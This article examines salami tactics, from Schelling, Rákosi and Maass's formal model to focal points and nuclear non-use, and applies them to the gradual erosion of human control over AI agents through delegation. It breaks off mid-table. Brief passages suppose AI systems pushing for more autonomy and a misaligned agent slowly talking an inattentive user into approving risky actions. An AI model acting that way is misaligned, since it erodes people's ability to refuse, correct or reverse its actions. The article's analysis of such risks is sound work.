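# Salami tactics and human control of AI: how authority is taken in small steps, and which limits resist it

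## What salami tactics are, and what they mean for control over AI

Salami tactics are a way of gaining, in small steps, something that others would resist if anyone tried to take it all at once. The American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling illustrated them in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), with the example of a child whose parent tells him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which hardly counts as going in. The parent allows it, so he stands up, with his feet no wetter than before. While the parent thinks this over, he starts wading, at first no deeper and then slightly deeper, arguing that the depth averages out because he keeps coming back. Soon the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

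The parent never found a good moment to object. Some researchers worry that people could lose authority over AI in the same way, through changes that each seem too minor to fight about.

### The basic terms

The parent's order implies a *commitment*, a stated or understood promise to respond if somebody does a certain thing, such as the American promise to defend West Berlin. A *threshold* is the point at which people understand a commitment to take effect, and it often lies beyond the literal wording. Schelling observed that even a government that guards its border firmly will hardly start a war the first time a few drunken foreign soldiers wander across. Governments also blur thresholds on purpose. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists, depending on whether it looked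 like the start of an attack on Formosa (Taiwan).

A *red line* is a threshold that somebody announces in advance that nobody may cross. President Kennedy drew one on 22 October 1962, when he said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself. A *focal point* is an option that people pick because each expects the others to pick it, usually because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station both head for the big clock. Whether a threshold holds depends a lot on whether it stands out in this way, as the water's edge does for someone wading in and knee depth does not.

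A *probe* is a small, deniable trespass that tests whether the other side will honour its commitment. One side stops a convoy or flies over a border, and calls it a mistake if anybody protests. If nobody does, it continues, and the trespass becomes a precedent. A *fait accompli* is a change made without consent, which leaves the other side to accept it or take on the burden of undoing it. In 1945 French troops under de Gaulle occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. The French army depended on American supplies, so President Truman easily reversed the occupation by cutting off those supplies until the army withdrew.

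Rivals operate in the *gray zone* when they deliberately stay below the level that would trigger open conflict. The term has its own literature and critics. The usual example is China's patrols and construction around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea.

Salami tactics can use all of these. A *slice* is one step, too small by itself to provoke a serious response. The *slicer* is the party that gains from the steps, and the *defender* is the party whose control shrinks.

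### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase came out of Hungary in the late 1940s, where the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi used it to describe how his party had disposed of its rivals. He later explained the method in a party journal, and TIME reported on his account in April 1952. In the free elections of 1945 the Communists had won 17 per cent of the vote, against 56.5 per cent for the Smallholders Party. Rákosi's method was to join a coalition, keep the other parties divided and hesitant, and ask for "a little more each day". The Communists first requested only state control of the banks, and later the nationalisation of three big ones. In industry they began with state management of the mines, extended it to the largest machinery plants, and finished with nationalisation. Rákosi admitted that the party had discussed its final aim, a dictatorship of the proletariat, only before limited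 audiences, because open talk of it would have alarmed the coalition partners.

The Smallholders made some of the cuts to their party themselves. On 12 March 1946, they expelled 20 of their own deputies, hoping to pacify the Soviet-backed left, which had held a mass demonstration in Budapest five days earlier. The Orange Files' *The Second Hungarian Republic (1946–1949)* treats these expulsions as the first appearance of salami tactics.

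Rákosi's story has an exception. The Communists demanded control of the Ministry of the Interior, which ran the secret police, from the first day and refused to share it. *Salami and Reparations*, a critical account from the left, says the party used this ministry to "unmask" the Smallholders' leaders and remove them. Soviet troops were also in the country, so it is hard to know how much the party achieved through small steps and how much through fear. It may not have followed a plan at all. Mark Mazower (1998), in *Dark Continent*, his history of twentieth-century Europe, treats salami tactics as a pattern that commentators later read into Communist takeovers that had been muddled and opportunistic. Rákosi, writing as the victor, had good reason to make them look planned.

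Schelling applied the idea to rivalry between states, and the political scientist Richard Maass later defined it more tightly. His *Salami Tactics*, which also contains a formal model of when the tactic is worth using, identifies four features. There must be a *rivalry*, a lasting contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so that small acts matter for what they may lead to. One side must act by *fait accompli*, so that the other has to start a fight to restore the old situation. The act must be *limited in scope*, so that undoing it would be worse for the defender than accepting the loss. And there must be a *prospect of repetition*. Maass does not require a master plan, since an early success can open possibilities that the side using the tactic had not foreseen. Nor does he require a second success. He treats salami tactics as a policy, so a defender who stops the first slice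 has still faced them.

Rákosi's own case doesn't quite fit this definition. A fait accompli happens without the other side's consent, but many of the steps he describes were demands that his partners granted under pressure. The difference matters for AI because people willingly grant most of the authority that AI systems now have.

### A slice of authority over AI

*Human control* here means people's ability to decide, refuse, correct or reverse what an AI system does. *Delegation* means handing a decision or task to an AI system, with or without human approval of each act. A slice of authority over AI is a small change that weakens one of those four abilities or lets the system act on something it could not act on before.

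For decades, engineers have graded how much they delegate to machines. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. According to a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, the computer acts at Sheridan and Verplank's fifth level if a human approves, at the sixth unless a human stops it in time, and at the seventh it acts and then informs the human. Those three levels form the middle of the simpler ladder below.

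| Rung | What the AI system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers options or recommends one | Decides and acts |
| Approval | Prepares the act and waits for a yes | Says yes or no each time |
| Veto | Acts after a set delay | Stops the act, if paying attention |
| Report | Acts at once and tells someone afterwards | Reverses what is still reversible |
| Own choice | Picks the tasks as well as the means | Sets outer limits, or switches it off |

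Suppose the purchasing officer at a firm of two hundred people uses an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. In January the agent compares three laptop suppliers and recommends one, and she places the order. She nearly always follows its recommendations, so the firm lets it fill in the form, and she clicks to send it. In summer she goes on holiday, orders pile up, and someone changes the setting so that the agent sends each order at five o'clock unless she cancels it. She cancels about one in a hundred. The delay irritates people, so the agent starts sending orders immediately and she gets a summary on Fridays. The summaries look sensible, and by December the agent has a better grasp of the stock and prices than she does, and the firm asks it to work out what to buy and which suppliers to drop.

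Each change saved time, and the record from the previous stage supported it. In January she chose every purchase with some help from software. By December the software was choosing what the firm needed, and she was reading about its choices. If someone had proposed that whole change in a single meeting, people would have asked about fraud, liability and her job.

The steps by which an AI gains authority are not equal in size, even if they feel that way at the time. When an AI that needed approval for each order can instead place orders unless someone vetoes them, an order that nobody looks at goes out instead of being held. When it only has to report orders after placing them, people can no longer refuse an order and can only try to reverse it. Returning a laptop is easy, but winning back a supplier who has found other customers is much harder.

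The setting on the screen can also overstate how much control the user has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. A purchasing officer who clicks yes without reading is nominally on the approval rung but in practice close to the report rung. Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about the danger tests that AI companies use: an agent that can earn money on its own after a simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

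An agent can gain authority without moving to a higher level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy, which is how far its designers let it work without the user, from its agency, which depends largely on the tools it has. The purchasing agent could stay at the approval level all year while its spending limit rises tenfold and it gains access to the firm's bank account. Feng and colleagues also insist that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can still have to ask before every step, so better technology does not by itself raise an agent's level. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to grade agents that organisations build for themselves, and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

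How close anyone is to the top rung depends on how that rung is defined. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, describes a progression among its human staff that fits the ladder well. A new employee gets a specified fault to fix, a more experienced one gets a goal, and the most senior decide which problems deserve work at all. Anthropic uses the same progression to gauge how far Claude has come. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a judgment from a 2025 work that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That judgment is already old for this field, and "fully autonomous" is a high bar. At the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch, so a system could choose many of its own tasks and still fall short of that level.

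Delegation is not always a loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that someone can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A purchasing officer who stops choosing staplers has given up nothing she cares about. But she can go from delegating staplers to delegating supplier contracts in small steps, and nothing marks the step at which she starts giving up decisions she cares about.

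### Slicers and defenders

Companies, states and AI systems could each erode human control in small steps. Companies can let their products do more without asking, or loosen their *safety frameworks* (a developer's own published rules on what it will do when its models reach stated danger levels) a clause at a time. Customers help by leaving products to work unattended for longer. Anthropic's societal-impacts research found that the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code, its programming agent, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. States can hand military and police decisions to machines piece by piece, under pressure from rivals who may be doing the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that a government that turns down a superior system can look irresponsible. AI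 systems might also push for more autonomy. Feng and colleagues ask how designers could stop a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, from gradually talking an inattentive user into approving risky actions. They raise this as an open question and do not report a case of it.

The steps may also be unplanned. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects firms to replace human managers with AI because a firm that held back would fall behind its competitors, even though none wishes to surrender authority. Once AI-run operations set the pace, everyone would need more AI to keep up, and eventually nobody could remove the systems without risking collapse. This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in gradual scenarios of this kind. Each step would still look too small to resist to the people losing authority, but calling this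 salami tactics stretches the term, since Maass's definition requires a rivalry and a policy, and here there is neither.

The defender varies by case. Against a company, it is the customers, the regulators and sometimes the company's own staff. Against a state, it is the citizens, with their courts and legislatures, and possibly a foreign government, since the arms-control paper suggests that each country might do well to insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons. Against an AI system, it is whoever set the system's permissions, often the same company that uses salami tactics on its customers. In the unplanned case, the defenders are the firms and people who delegate, and each of them gains from the next step.

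So it is misleading to speak of "humanity" defending its control. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can have control of a situation while another has lost it. The director of the imaginary firm may feel more in charge of spending in December than in January, while the purchasing officer feels the reverse. They also count it as a failure of control when a group cannot come together to choose goals, and humanity is the largest and least organised group. Schelling's parent could decide alone when the child had gone too far, but no single body can make or keep a commitment on behalf of everyone AI affects. Where there is no slicer, a threat has nobody to deter, and any limit has to bind the people who would profit from passing it.

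## Why each small step goes unanswered

Schelling's parent was stronger than the child, and the purchasing officer in the imaginary firm could have changed the agent's settings back at any time, yet neither acted. The plainest reason is that a quarrel over one small step usually does more harm than the step itself. People may also overlook a slow change, although one of the two researchers who published the best-known experiments on this no longer supports them. By the tenth step, people may have fewer means of resisting than they had at the first, or may no longer want to resist.

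### When giving way is the sensible choice

The formal model in Maass's *Salami Tactics* has two moves. One state decides whether to take something by fait accompli. Its rival, the defender, then either accepts the new situation or responds, with force or with something milder such as sanctions. Four quantities settle the defender's choice:

- i is what the defender loses by this step.
- x is what it expects to lose later if it lets this step pass.
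- r is what a response would cost it.
- v is the chance that the response reverses the step.

Accepting costs the defender i + x. Responding costs r for certain, and because the response fails with probability 1 − v, it also costs (1 − v)(i + x) on average. Comparing the two, the defender does better to accept whenever

r > v(i + x).

The right-hand side is the loss the defender can expect to prevent by responding. A rational defender gives way when the cost of responding, r, is greater than that loss. The numbers below are invented, with r fixed at 10.

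| Situation | i | x | v | Loss a response would save, v(i + x) | The defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss at once | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | resists |
| One slice out of ten | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | accepts |
| The whole loss, when reversal is unlikely | 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | accepts |
| The first slice, when the defender foresees the series | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 11 | resists |

This defender would fight to keep 20, yet it loses all 20 by giving up two at a time. A war or a lawsuit burdens the defender just as heavily when the provocation is tiny, so no single slice justifies one. If the defender had a response that carried a burden of only 1, it would resist every slice, since each puts 3.5 at stake. This is why Maass advises governments to prepare responses that are less burdensome than war.

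In the third row, the defender has come to rely on the slicer, and the chance of a successful reversal has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. It is now not worth fighting even for the whole 20, so the slicer can take everything that remains in one step.

Schelling compared the defender's position to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which blames an accident on whichever party could still have avoided it after the other no longer could. When both sides dread a collision, he wrote, the advantage often goes to the one who arranges things to suit himself and leaves the other with the last chance to avoid it, as a fait accompli does.

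In the second row of the table, the defender also misjudges its future losses. After the first of ten slices it still has 18 to lose but expects to lose 5, and it keeps underestimating what is left until the eighth slice. So "rational" here means sensible given the defender's beliefs, even though its beliefs about the future are wrong.

A better forecast would help, but only to a limited extent. With r = 10 and v = 0.5, the present and later losses must total more than 20 before a response is worthwhile. A defender who correctly foresees exactly ten slices of 2 therefore does equally well by responding or giving way. Each slice that passes also leaves less to save. A defender who works out the pattern at the sixth slice has 10 left to protect, and a response would save 5 of it on average, which is too little to make responding worthwhile unless it can also win back the earlier slices.

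So a slicer has good reason to keep the defender's estimate of x low. Maass shows how the United States did this while taking Florida from Spain. In 1810 President Madison sent a single agent to encourage a rebellion in West Florida, and he annexed the district around Baton Rouge a month after rebels seized its fort. The United States annexed Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. President Monroe rebuked him sharply enough to persuade the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had acted on his own, and the Americans offered Spain the concession it most wanted, a firm border with Spanish Mexico.

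The other quantities also gave Spain reason not to fight. Rebellions were breaking up its empire in Latin America, so a war with the United States would have been ruinous, and the European powers agreed in October 1818 to deny Spain military aid. With one fort left in Florida, Spain had almost no chance of winning the province back, and it agreed to cede it in 1819. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated the treaty's new border between the United States and Spanish Mexico, told his minister in Mexico to ask about moving it.

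Maass chose his cases, Florida and Russia in Georgia and Ukraine, because they fit the model closely, so they illustrate it well but can't test it. To indicate how common the method is, he cites the political scientist Dan Altman. By Altman's count, states since the First World War have gained territory about nine times as often by simply taking it as by extracting it with a threat. The figure doesn't show how many attempts failed, and taking territory this way can mean one large grab as easily as a small slice. It does suggest that when territory changes hands without the owner's agreement, one state has usually taken it first and left the other to react.

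### When the step also helps the defender

Maass's model covers only rivals. He leaves cases where the two sides value a change differently for further research. Delegation to AI is often such a case. When the agent began filling in order forms, the purchasing officer lost a little control but saved some time in the morning.

The model can take account of this with one more term. Let b be the benefit that the step brings to the defender, and let x stand for later losses after subtracting any later benefits. Accepting now costs i + x − b. A successful reversal restores the lost control and also throws away the benefit, so the defender accepts when

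r > v(i + x − b).

The extra term is an addition to Maass's original model, and the numbers that follow are invented, like the earlier ones.

The defender who foresaw the whole series resisted the first slice because a response would prevent a loss of 11 and cause a loss of 10. Suppose that slice also brings a benefit of 3. A response would then prevent a loss of only 0.5 × (22 − 3), or 9.5, which is less than 10, so the defender lets the step through even though it foresees the rest of the series.

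If b is larger than i + x, the right-hand side is negative, and the defender accepts even when responding takes no effort. This matters for software, where taking back a permission may at first take almost no effort. In spring the officer can undo any change in a minute and be sure the undo works, so r is close to 0 and v is close to 1. If she leaves the agent's new powers in place, she does so because they help, not because they are hard to remove.

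By December, when the agent knows the prices better than she does, going back might mean hiring someone. Say that r has risen to 10 and v has dropped to 0.2. For a step with i = 2 and x = 5, a response would then save 1.4, well below r, even if the benefit had vanished. A person can begin delegating for the benefit and continue because stopping has become expensive, without making a decision that looked foolish at the time.

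If b exceeds everything the delegator will lose, she is still right to delegate, and it would be odd to call her a victim of salami tactics. But b is easier to see than x, because the benefit appears this week as hours saved, while the later loss is a guess about years to come. The benefit and the loss may also fall on different people. A director who counts the firm's savings but leaves out what the purchasing department can no longer do for itself will find that almost every step passes the test.

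### Whether people notice gradual change

Everything so far assumes that the defender sees each step and weighs it. Another explanation is that people don't notice slow change, or notice it but fail to register what it means. Psychologists have found that people often miss gradual changes to a picture they are looking at. This gives the explanation some support, though the same may not hold for conduct.

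*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four experiments in which participants checked someone else's honesty. Participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the sum inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. They earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved. One time in ten, the computer checked the estimate, and they paid a $5 penalty if it was too far out.

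The jars always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates. Approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents but carried an average penalty of 50 cents, so participants gained only about 6 cents on average by being dishonest.

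| Experiment | People | Approved inflated estimates after a gradual rise | Approved them after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approvers gained by approving | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| 2: the same, but approvers later made their own estimates | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| 3: approvers gained by approving | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| 3: approvers received a fixed fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 4: approvers earned $1 for each correct verdict | 65 | 19% | 3% |

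In the second experiment, people who had watched the slow rise later gave an average estimate of $11.14 for the jars, against $10.23 in the other group. In the third, the gradual group took less time over each decision (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and was less likely to complete word fragments with words about wrongdoing, such as turning "F R _ _ _" into "fraud". Gino and Bazerman took this to mean that the gradual group was partly unaware of the cheating.

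One result from the first experiment doesn't fit that reading well. Only 26 per cent of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, and 61 per cent approved the one in round 12, though the two estimates differed by a single cent. Gino and Bazerman suggested that approvers might have been rewarding estimators for crossing the line only slightly, or might have grown used to repeated violations. Neither explanation relies much on approvers failing to notice a slow rise.

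A larger problem emerged in February 2025, when Bazerman posted a note on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. He also reported there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had access to the raw data. Separately, The Atlantic reported that an internal investigation at Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies any wrongdoing.

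A failed replication doesn't prove that the original data were false, and a single one can be bad luck. But one of the two authors has disowned the result of the pennies experiments, so it is weak evidence and shouldn't be cited as proof that people are blind to slow change.

Other research on gradual misconduct looks at people's own behaviour, and its findings conflict. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues, who found that getting away with minor infractions makes it easier for people to justify larger ones. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* likewise reports that people were less likely to act unethically when they met a large temptation abruptly than when the temptations grew. The effect weakened when researchers put people in a more vigilant frame of mind. By contrast,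 *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017), also based on four experiments, found that severe corruption was more likely when participants could engage in it straight away than when they had committed minor corruption first. The payoffs were the same size in both conditions, so they could not account for the difference.

It's hard to apply any of this to AI, because the purchasing officer is neither cheating nor dealing with someone who is. Welsh's finding probably comes closest, since "it handled the last hundred orders" is the same kind of justification as "nobody minded last time", although someone who justifies a step has noticed it.

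A plain record of every change would help people who fail to notice that an agent's permissions are growing. But if they notice each change and reasonably judge that it isn't worth objecting to, the record will only list things they have already agreed to. In Maass's model, defenders who knowingly let each step pass can lose just as much as those who miss the steps, so small steps still deserve to be taken seriously despite the collapse of the pennies experiments.

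### How each step changes the defender

The defender in the worked example stays the same throughout, but real defenders change, including in what they compare the next step with. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, 2022) treats tolerance of small changes as its own type of slippery slope. Whether a change seems small depends on the starting point. An agent that may spend $1,000 asks for $1,500, and later for $2,000. Each request looks modest beside the current limit, and nobody has any reason to bring up the previous year's limit of $200. Gino and Bazerman, drawing on earlier theorists, similarly suggested that gradual misconduct might be accepted because people judge each step against whatever they accepted last time. Their data no longer support this explanation, though it is plausible without them.

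A defender's values can change as well. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment about Gandhi. Gandhi refuses, at any price, a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he does not want people to die. Then somebody offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He takes it, because with 99 per cent of his pacifism he would still be no danger to anyone and he could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

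Suppose Gandhi decides, after careful thought, that five pills is the most he can safely take. A Gandhi with 95 per cent of the original pacifism then decides whether to take a sixth, and he cares slightly less about the matter and thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5 per cent more murderous than himself, he ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi. Nobody deceives him at any point, and each pill is an acceptable deal by the standards he holds when he takes it.

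The example is deliberately absurd, since no pill does this to a purchasing officer, but it isolates a situation in which accepting one step changes how the next will be judged. Something similar could happen to a firm. An officer who has stopped choosing suppliers may come to think of the task as drudgery, and if she leaves, her successor may never have thought of it as part of the job. The successor would then put a lower value on i, the control that the next step takes away, and that value would accurately reflect her own preferences.

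Alexander also describes a case in which the defending side shrinks with each step. In his example, 49 per cent of a country's people are atheists who hate religion, and the rest belong to 51 small faiths with 1 per cent each. The government proposes to ban the Taoists. The Zoroastrians have never liked the Taoists, so they go along with it, and they also accept bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. That leaves 48 per cent of the population with a faith to defend, against 49 per cent who would ban them all. Each ban removed people who would have voted against the next one, so the majority shifted even though nobody's opinions changed and everybody was watching.

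A step can also take away a means of resisting. Alexander gives the example of a public that lets the government monitor all communications and then cannot secretly organise against a coup. He doubts that this is really a slippery slope, since it amounts to ordinary advice not to give up useful tools. In Maass's terms it still belongs with the other steps, because giving up a tool raises r or lowers v for every later step. For AI, this may be the most important kind of change. A firm that lets its last experienced buyer go keeps all its formal authority and can still revoke the AI agent's permissions at any time, but it would then have nobody to do the buying.

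### When slicing fails, and why foresight is not enough

Slicers sometimes misjudge how much the defender will tolerate. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used salami tactics in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He suggested more tentatively that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that the attackers hoped would be too small to draw an American response. The Soviet moves in Cuba ended in a nuclear crisis, and the Korean War lasted three years.

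Maass gives two ways this happens. The slicer may underestimate how much the defender values the thing at stake, or may provoke the defender into demonstrating its resolve. Success can also lead to failure, because the more often and more brazenly a state slices, the more its rival will suspect that it does not intend to stop. In the model, that suspicion is a rise in x, so a long run of slices can raise x enough to make resistance worthwhile.

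This brake is missing when authority shifts gradually without anyone deliberately taking it. A government that sees a rival extend its patrols for the fifth time learns something about what the rival wants. But a firm that gives its agent a fifth new permission because the first four worked well learns only that the agent is useful. The good results lower the firm's estimate of x, even though its growing dependence on the agent should raise it.

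A response doesn't always mean that slicing has failed, either. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, and by the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion. Russia kept Crimea. Maass's model covers this case from the slicer's side. A state that expects punishment should still go ahead if

(1 − v)(i + x) > c + u,

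where x is now the further gain that the slicer itself hopes for, c is the cost of carrying out the step and u is the punishment. If the defender has little chance of reversing the step, a slicer who wants the prize badly enough will pay for it.

In the table, a defender who foresaw the whole series had reason to resist the first slice, by 11 to 10. But the formula assumes that a successful response saves everything in x, which is true only if the beaten slicer gives up. If the slicer can easily try again next month, the defender loses 10 with each response, and by the third it has lost 30 to protect 22. If both sides understand this, the slicer can accept losing the first few rounds, and the defender may not resist them.

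The person who sees where the small steps lead may also not be the one who decides. A Zoroastrian can see where the ban on the Taoists is leading, but still needs fifty other faiths to see it and act together, including several that stand to gain from the ban after next. An engineer who warns that the firm is becoming dependent on its purchasing agent has the same problem if the decision belongs to the director, who gets the savings.

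Gandhi's case is the clearest, because he can foresee the whole slope and has only himself to persuade. He could refuse the first pill, but he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Foresight shows him that he needs a binding limit but won't stop him by itself, so Alexander recommends that he settle on five pills and set a penalty for going further. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

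It helps to set a limit early, and at a point that stands out. Alexander's other example is a man playing a computer game who has work in the morning and means to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. They seem so again at 12:10, and so on until the sun comes up. If he thinks about this during the evening, he can treat midnight as the limit and tell himself that the alternative to stopping then is playing all night. If he first thinks about it at 12:01, he has to choose a later time such as 12:10, which doesn't stand out.

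## Why some lines hold and others do not

The man at the computer can decide alone to stop at midnight, but rivals have to settle on the same limit as each other, and in a war or a crisis they usually can't discuss it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that this leaves them with very few limits to choose from, all of them focal points such as a river or a border.

### How people agree without talking

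Schelling built the argument on puzzles he tried on an informal sample of people. In one, two parachutists land some distance apart with copies of the same map and have to find each other without communicating. One version of the map showed a single house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house and would all have met. Four chose crossroads, each a different one. A crossroads is as good a meeting place as a house, but the map had many, so each parachutist would have to guess which one the other had chosen.

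Another puzzle added a conflict of interest. Two commanders each want as much of an area as they can get, but neither wants a battle. Each must order his troops to occupy a line without knowing the other's orders, and they will fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap. A river crossed the map, and fourteen players on each side drew their line along it. The other fifteen players drew fourteen different lines. If Schelling had matched those fifteen against each other, only one of the 56 possible pairings would have avoided a battle.

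Players even accepted results they had just been arguing against. In a third puzzle, one player has lost $16 and the other has found it. The loser offers a reward of $2 and the finder demands half. Each must then write down a claim, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than $16. Before they write, a mediator suggests $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, then leaves. All fifteen people Schelling asked, eight losers and seven finders, wrote down the mediator's figures. The mediator had no power over them, but his division was the only one each could expect the other to have in mind.

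The same logic applies when the two sides can talk. Over most of the range in dispute, each side would rather give a little more ground than have no agreement, and each suspects this of the other. So a side that steps back has to give the other some reason to believe that it will stop there. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can plausibly retreat to 50 and hold, but if he drops to 49, the other side expects him to keep sliding. Troops who fall back to a river can convince the enemy that they will make a stand there, but if they stop half a mile behind it, they seem only to have paused. The attacker benefits too, because he can push the enemy back to the river without appearing to want everything beyond it. Whoever holds at such a place can argue that there is no other equally obvious place to stop.

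The armies could cross the water, but they stay where they are because each commander expects the other to treat a crossing as the start of something larger, and each knows that the other expects this of him. So showing that a line is arbitrary is not enough to discredit it. An unfair line can also hold. In the map puzzle, the parachutist who lands far from the house does most of the walking because otherwise he and the other parachutist would not meet at all.

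Schelling's samples were small, and he wrote that his analysis gave him no strong sense of how likely rivals are to find a limit in a real war. He saw its use as showing where to look for one.

### Gas and the Yalu

The armies that fought each other in Europe during the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it in the fighting. Schelling asked what other rule they could have shared. They might have used gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only from shells or vehicles, or only after a warning. Several of these rules make sense, and some might have affected the outcome of the war less than a complete ban. But unlike "no gas", "some gas" could mean any of dozens of rules, so a government that preferred one of them would have had to guess that its enemy was thinking of the same one. A wrong guess might have ended the chance of any limit.

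The same reasoning applies when states join other people's wars. The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but sent no troops. It could have added air support and still made clear that it would not send ground troops. If it had sent a few battalions, however, it could not have shown where the number would stop, because zero is the only number of soldiers that stands out as a limit.

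Korea's northern border follows the Yalu River, so a national boundary and a natural barrier coincide. American aircraft did not bomb bases on the Chinese side. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), describes how China's air force kept its part of the arrangement. Bombers from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before flying on to American targets, so that the raids would count as coming from North Korea. This took very little effort and showed the Americans that China still accepted the rule, though it could not have fooled anyone about where the bombers came from.

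China and North Korea also refrained from bombing the port of Pusan, on which the American army depended, or American bases in Japan. Schelling gave these examples in *Arms and Influence*, in passages that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints. He added that within such limits the two sides fought as hard as they could.

The Yalu did not keep China out of the war. When American forces were close to conquering all of North Korea, Chinese armies crossed the river in force. Schelling thought they came because they needed to stop the conquest, not because the Americans had broken a rule first. So the river limited American bombing for the rest of the war but did not limit the Chinese army. Both sides can see from a conspicuous line where a limit would be, but that doesn't give either side a reason to keep to it when the stakes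 rise.

### Nuclear weapons and the years of non-use

The gap between "none" and "some" is widest with nuclear weapons. In Isegoria's extracts, Schelling argues that if the United States had allowed itself one nuclear strike in Korea, on the bridge over the Yalu, a second target nearly as tempting would have turned up, and then a third. Similarly, a limit of ten weapons would raise the question of why an eleventh is not allowed.

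An obvious objection is that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not match any real difference in destruction. By the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners saw no reason to treat the small ones differently. Schelling answered in *The Strategy of Conflict* that small nuclear weapons made a partial limit harder to find, because they filled the gap between large and small and left no natural place to stop. He proposed an exercise in which people would try to win a prize by separately writing down the same limit on the use of nuclear weapons, based on size, targets, warnings or anything else. He predicted that people who chose a simple limit, such as no use at all, would match one another, while those who chose a more refined one would match almost nobody. He did not claim that the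 exercise would prove which limits last.

A line of this kind can also grow stronger with age. During the Korean War the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use nuclear weapons, and the United States did not use them. Schelling thought there were more than enough reasons for that decision, but he did not recall anyone in the American government worrying about spoiling a tradition of non-use, which did not yet exist. In September 1964 President Johnson said, "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," and added that using a nuclear weapon now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling took the nineteen years to be part of the reason it would be so grave a decision. Every war that passed without a nuclear weapon gave each government more grounds to expect restraint from the others, and the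 first government to break the record would give up more by doing so.

Governments also spent money on the expectation that the line between conventional and nuclear war would hold. In the 1960s the Kennedy administration pressed NATO to build up expensive conventional forces so that it could fight in Europe without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially held that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear, but it also bought aircraft able to drop conventional bombs there. Schelling considered this one of the most important arms understandings of the Cold War, although the Soviet Union denied that it existed. The purchases are better evidence than the declarations, since a government has little to gain from paying for a conventional capability that would be useless in a war bound to turn nuclear.

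President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to get rid of the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. But Schelling could not recall any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use one to avoid defeat in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

He became less sure what a single breach would do. In 1960 he wrote that one use would discredit the limit for all time. By 2005 he thought it might make nuclear weapons seem like effective military tools, or it might repeat the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the prohibition. No such breach has occurred, so neither possibility has been tested.

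### How much fear of retaliation explains

A simpler explanation is that each side held back because the other could retaliate in the same way. This explains some of the lines better than others.

| Line | Limits that were harder to share | Could the country spared have replied in kind? |
|---|---|---|
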